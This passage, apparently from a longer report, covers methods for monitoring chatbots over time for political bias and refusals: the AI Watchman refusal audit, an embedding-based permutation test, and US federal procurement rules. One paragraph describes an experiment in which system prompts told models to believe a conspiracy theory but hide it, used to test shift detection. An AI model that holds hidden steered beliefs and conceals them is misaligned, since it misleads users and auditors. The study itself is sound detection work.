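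Using fresh news makes it hard to train a model for the test, but it also makes comparisons over time less reliable, because a change in the scores could come from the news or from the model. Running some old reports alongside the new ones would help show which. The main measure also relies on word frequencies, so it counts an answer that repeats the asker's identity as different from the others even if the content is the same. Haque and colleagues sensibly treat high scores as a reason for people to read the answers, not as proof of bias.

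### Watching for change

Metaxa and Engler argued in August 2026 that occasional audits are not enough. Researchers cannot go back and question last month's version of a chatbot, so a study of how chatbots affected an election needs records that someone began collecting beforehand. Citing two decades of social media research, they also argue that companies will not reliably provide such data. They accept that continuous monitoring is expensive, especially across many topics, models and languages.

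Metaxa and Engler's example is AI Watchman, a system built by Dai and colleagues. It covers 421 social issues with 3,121 Wikipedia pages and asks each model to repeat the text of every page. A program counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't repeat" or an error code. This scheduled static audit measures how often models refuse to reproduce information, not their political positions. Metaxa and Engler describe the queries as weekly, but according to the original paper, the system checked only OpenAI's moderation filter weekly. It checked the language models every two weeks because each round took about ten days.

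Long texts make this much more expensive than a quiz. The median page has about 19,000 characters, or roughly 4,750 tokens, which a model has to read and then write out again. At the rate used above, one round would cost about $260 per model and a year of rounds about $6,800, while running the PCT every two weeks for a year would cost about $2. Dai and colleagues reduced their costs with batch processing and off-peak prices.

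AI Watchman recorded two notable changes in 2025. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent soon after. The Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication at the time. Metaxa and Engler note that GPT-5's rate returned to its earlier level a week later and that the data cannot prove a causal link.

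The percentages are based on at most ten pages per topic, so the rise on Israel represents at most four additional refusals. GPT-5's rise on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". With dozens of categories and several models, a few jumps of this size could occur by chance.

Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by sending four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

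| Page | Result in regular monitoring | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Not refused | 0 |

They conclude that refusals probably did increase. The repeated queries are good evidence that GPT-4.1 often refused these pages in September, but they cannot establish that it refused them less often in August, when each page got only one query per round. For example, if a model refuses the page on anti-abortion movements 75 percent of the time, two single queries will give different results in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5 percent of cases, even if its refusal rate has not changed.

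Monitoring therefore calls for more repeats of each prompt. Each round uses the same prompts, so the constant effect of their wording cancels when the auditor compares rounds, and random variation between repeats matters more. Five repeats on a fifth of the pages would cost about the same as one query on every page and give a much better record of how often the model refused each of those pages. Because this design covers fewer pages, an auditor could keep single queries for most topics and use repeats for the most politically sensitive ones.

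### Detecting a shift statistically

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a test that detects changes in a model's answers without scoring their politics. An auditor asks the model the same open-ended questions in two periods and collects several answers to each question. A program converts every answer into an embedding and averages the embeddings for each period. The test statistic *s* is the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is highest when they point in the same direction.

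The program then shuffles the answers to each question between the two periods and recalculates the similarity, many times over. If the date makes no difference, the real similarity should look like the shuffled ones. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which the two groups are at least as dissimilar as in the real data:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with } s^{*} \le s_{\text{observed}}}{\text{number of shuffles}}$$

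Kröger and Barkett simulated political and religious steering by changing the system prompts of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment, the new prompt told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not to mention it, and the questions were about politics in general. They also tested a real system prompt from Grok 4. The test's accuracy in detecting changed prompts ranged from 95 to 100 percent. Across all the experiments, it missed 10 of 454 changed prompts and raised a false alarm for 5 of 196 unchanged ones.

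The test's high accuracy may not hold for subtler changes, since most of the simulated prompts gave the model an entirely new belief. The test also detects any kind of change, so a developer's request for shorter answers could set it off. An alarm therefore still requires a political audit of the two sets of answers. Adding some non-political questions would show whether the change was limited to political topics.

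Repeated testing also produces false alarms, a problem Kröger and Barkett acknowledge. A monitor that tests 52 categories every week at the usual 5 percent threshold will raise an average of 2.6 false alarms a week, or about 135 a year. Dividing the threshold by 52 reduces this to about one false alarm every 20 weeks but makes small changes harder to detect. It might be more practical to collect new answers after an alarm and announce a change only if those differ too.

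### A test for federal procurement

Monitoring now has a legal use in the United States. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 requires language models that the federal government buys to meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", which are that they be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, explains how agencies should apply the principles. It exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

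The memo does not prescribe a test. Agencies must request a vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, resources for users and a way to report biased outputs. They may also request system prompts and the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations. The memo's example of such a method is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which closely resembles Anthropic's paired prompts. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

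The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, went further in a draft clause of June 2026. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that the draft would have let the government run automated tests for bias without disclosing its questions or methods. Once contractors identified a change that materially increased bias, they would have had seven days to report it. They would also have had to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model and provide access to both the old and new models for a minimum period. During this overlap, an auditor could give both models the same prompts.

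EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups objected that the draft did not explain how to measure neutrality, which would give the government wide discretion to fail a model for political reasons. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued a contract clause at the start of October, after incorporating some public comments but before formal rulemaking. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gives the clause's effective date as October 19.

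A static questionnaire would be a poor basis for a pass mark because someone would first have to decide which score is neutral, whereas paired prompts need only a standard of equal treatment. The executive order exempts partisan judgments that the user prompts, so a persona instruction would be an unsuitable test, and a cue about the asker would leave room for dispute over whether the user had asked for a partisan answer. Neither a static nor an experimental audit can establish whether a developer *intentionally* built in a bias, which is what the neutrality principle forbids.

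Paired prompts could still conflict with the truthfulness principle where the evidence favours one side. A workable rule would therefore limit them to disputes about values and require factual questions to be tested for correctness. It would also have to specify the judge and the number of pairs. If a model passes 95 percent of the pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points with 100 pairs and just over one with 1,350. The actual margin would be somewhat larger because pairs on the same topic are not independent.

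Secret questions would make it harder for vendors to train for the test, but a vendor that failed could not check the result. The June draft partly addressed this by requiring the government to disclose its reasons for terminating a contract. The government could also publish each set of questions after using it and write a new set for the next round, so that outsiders could rerun the old test.
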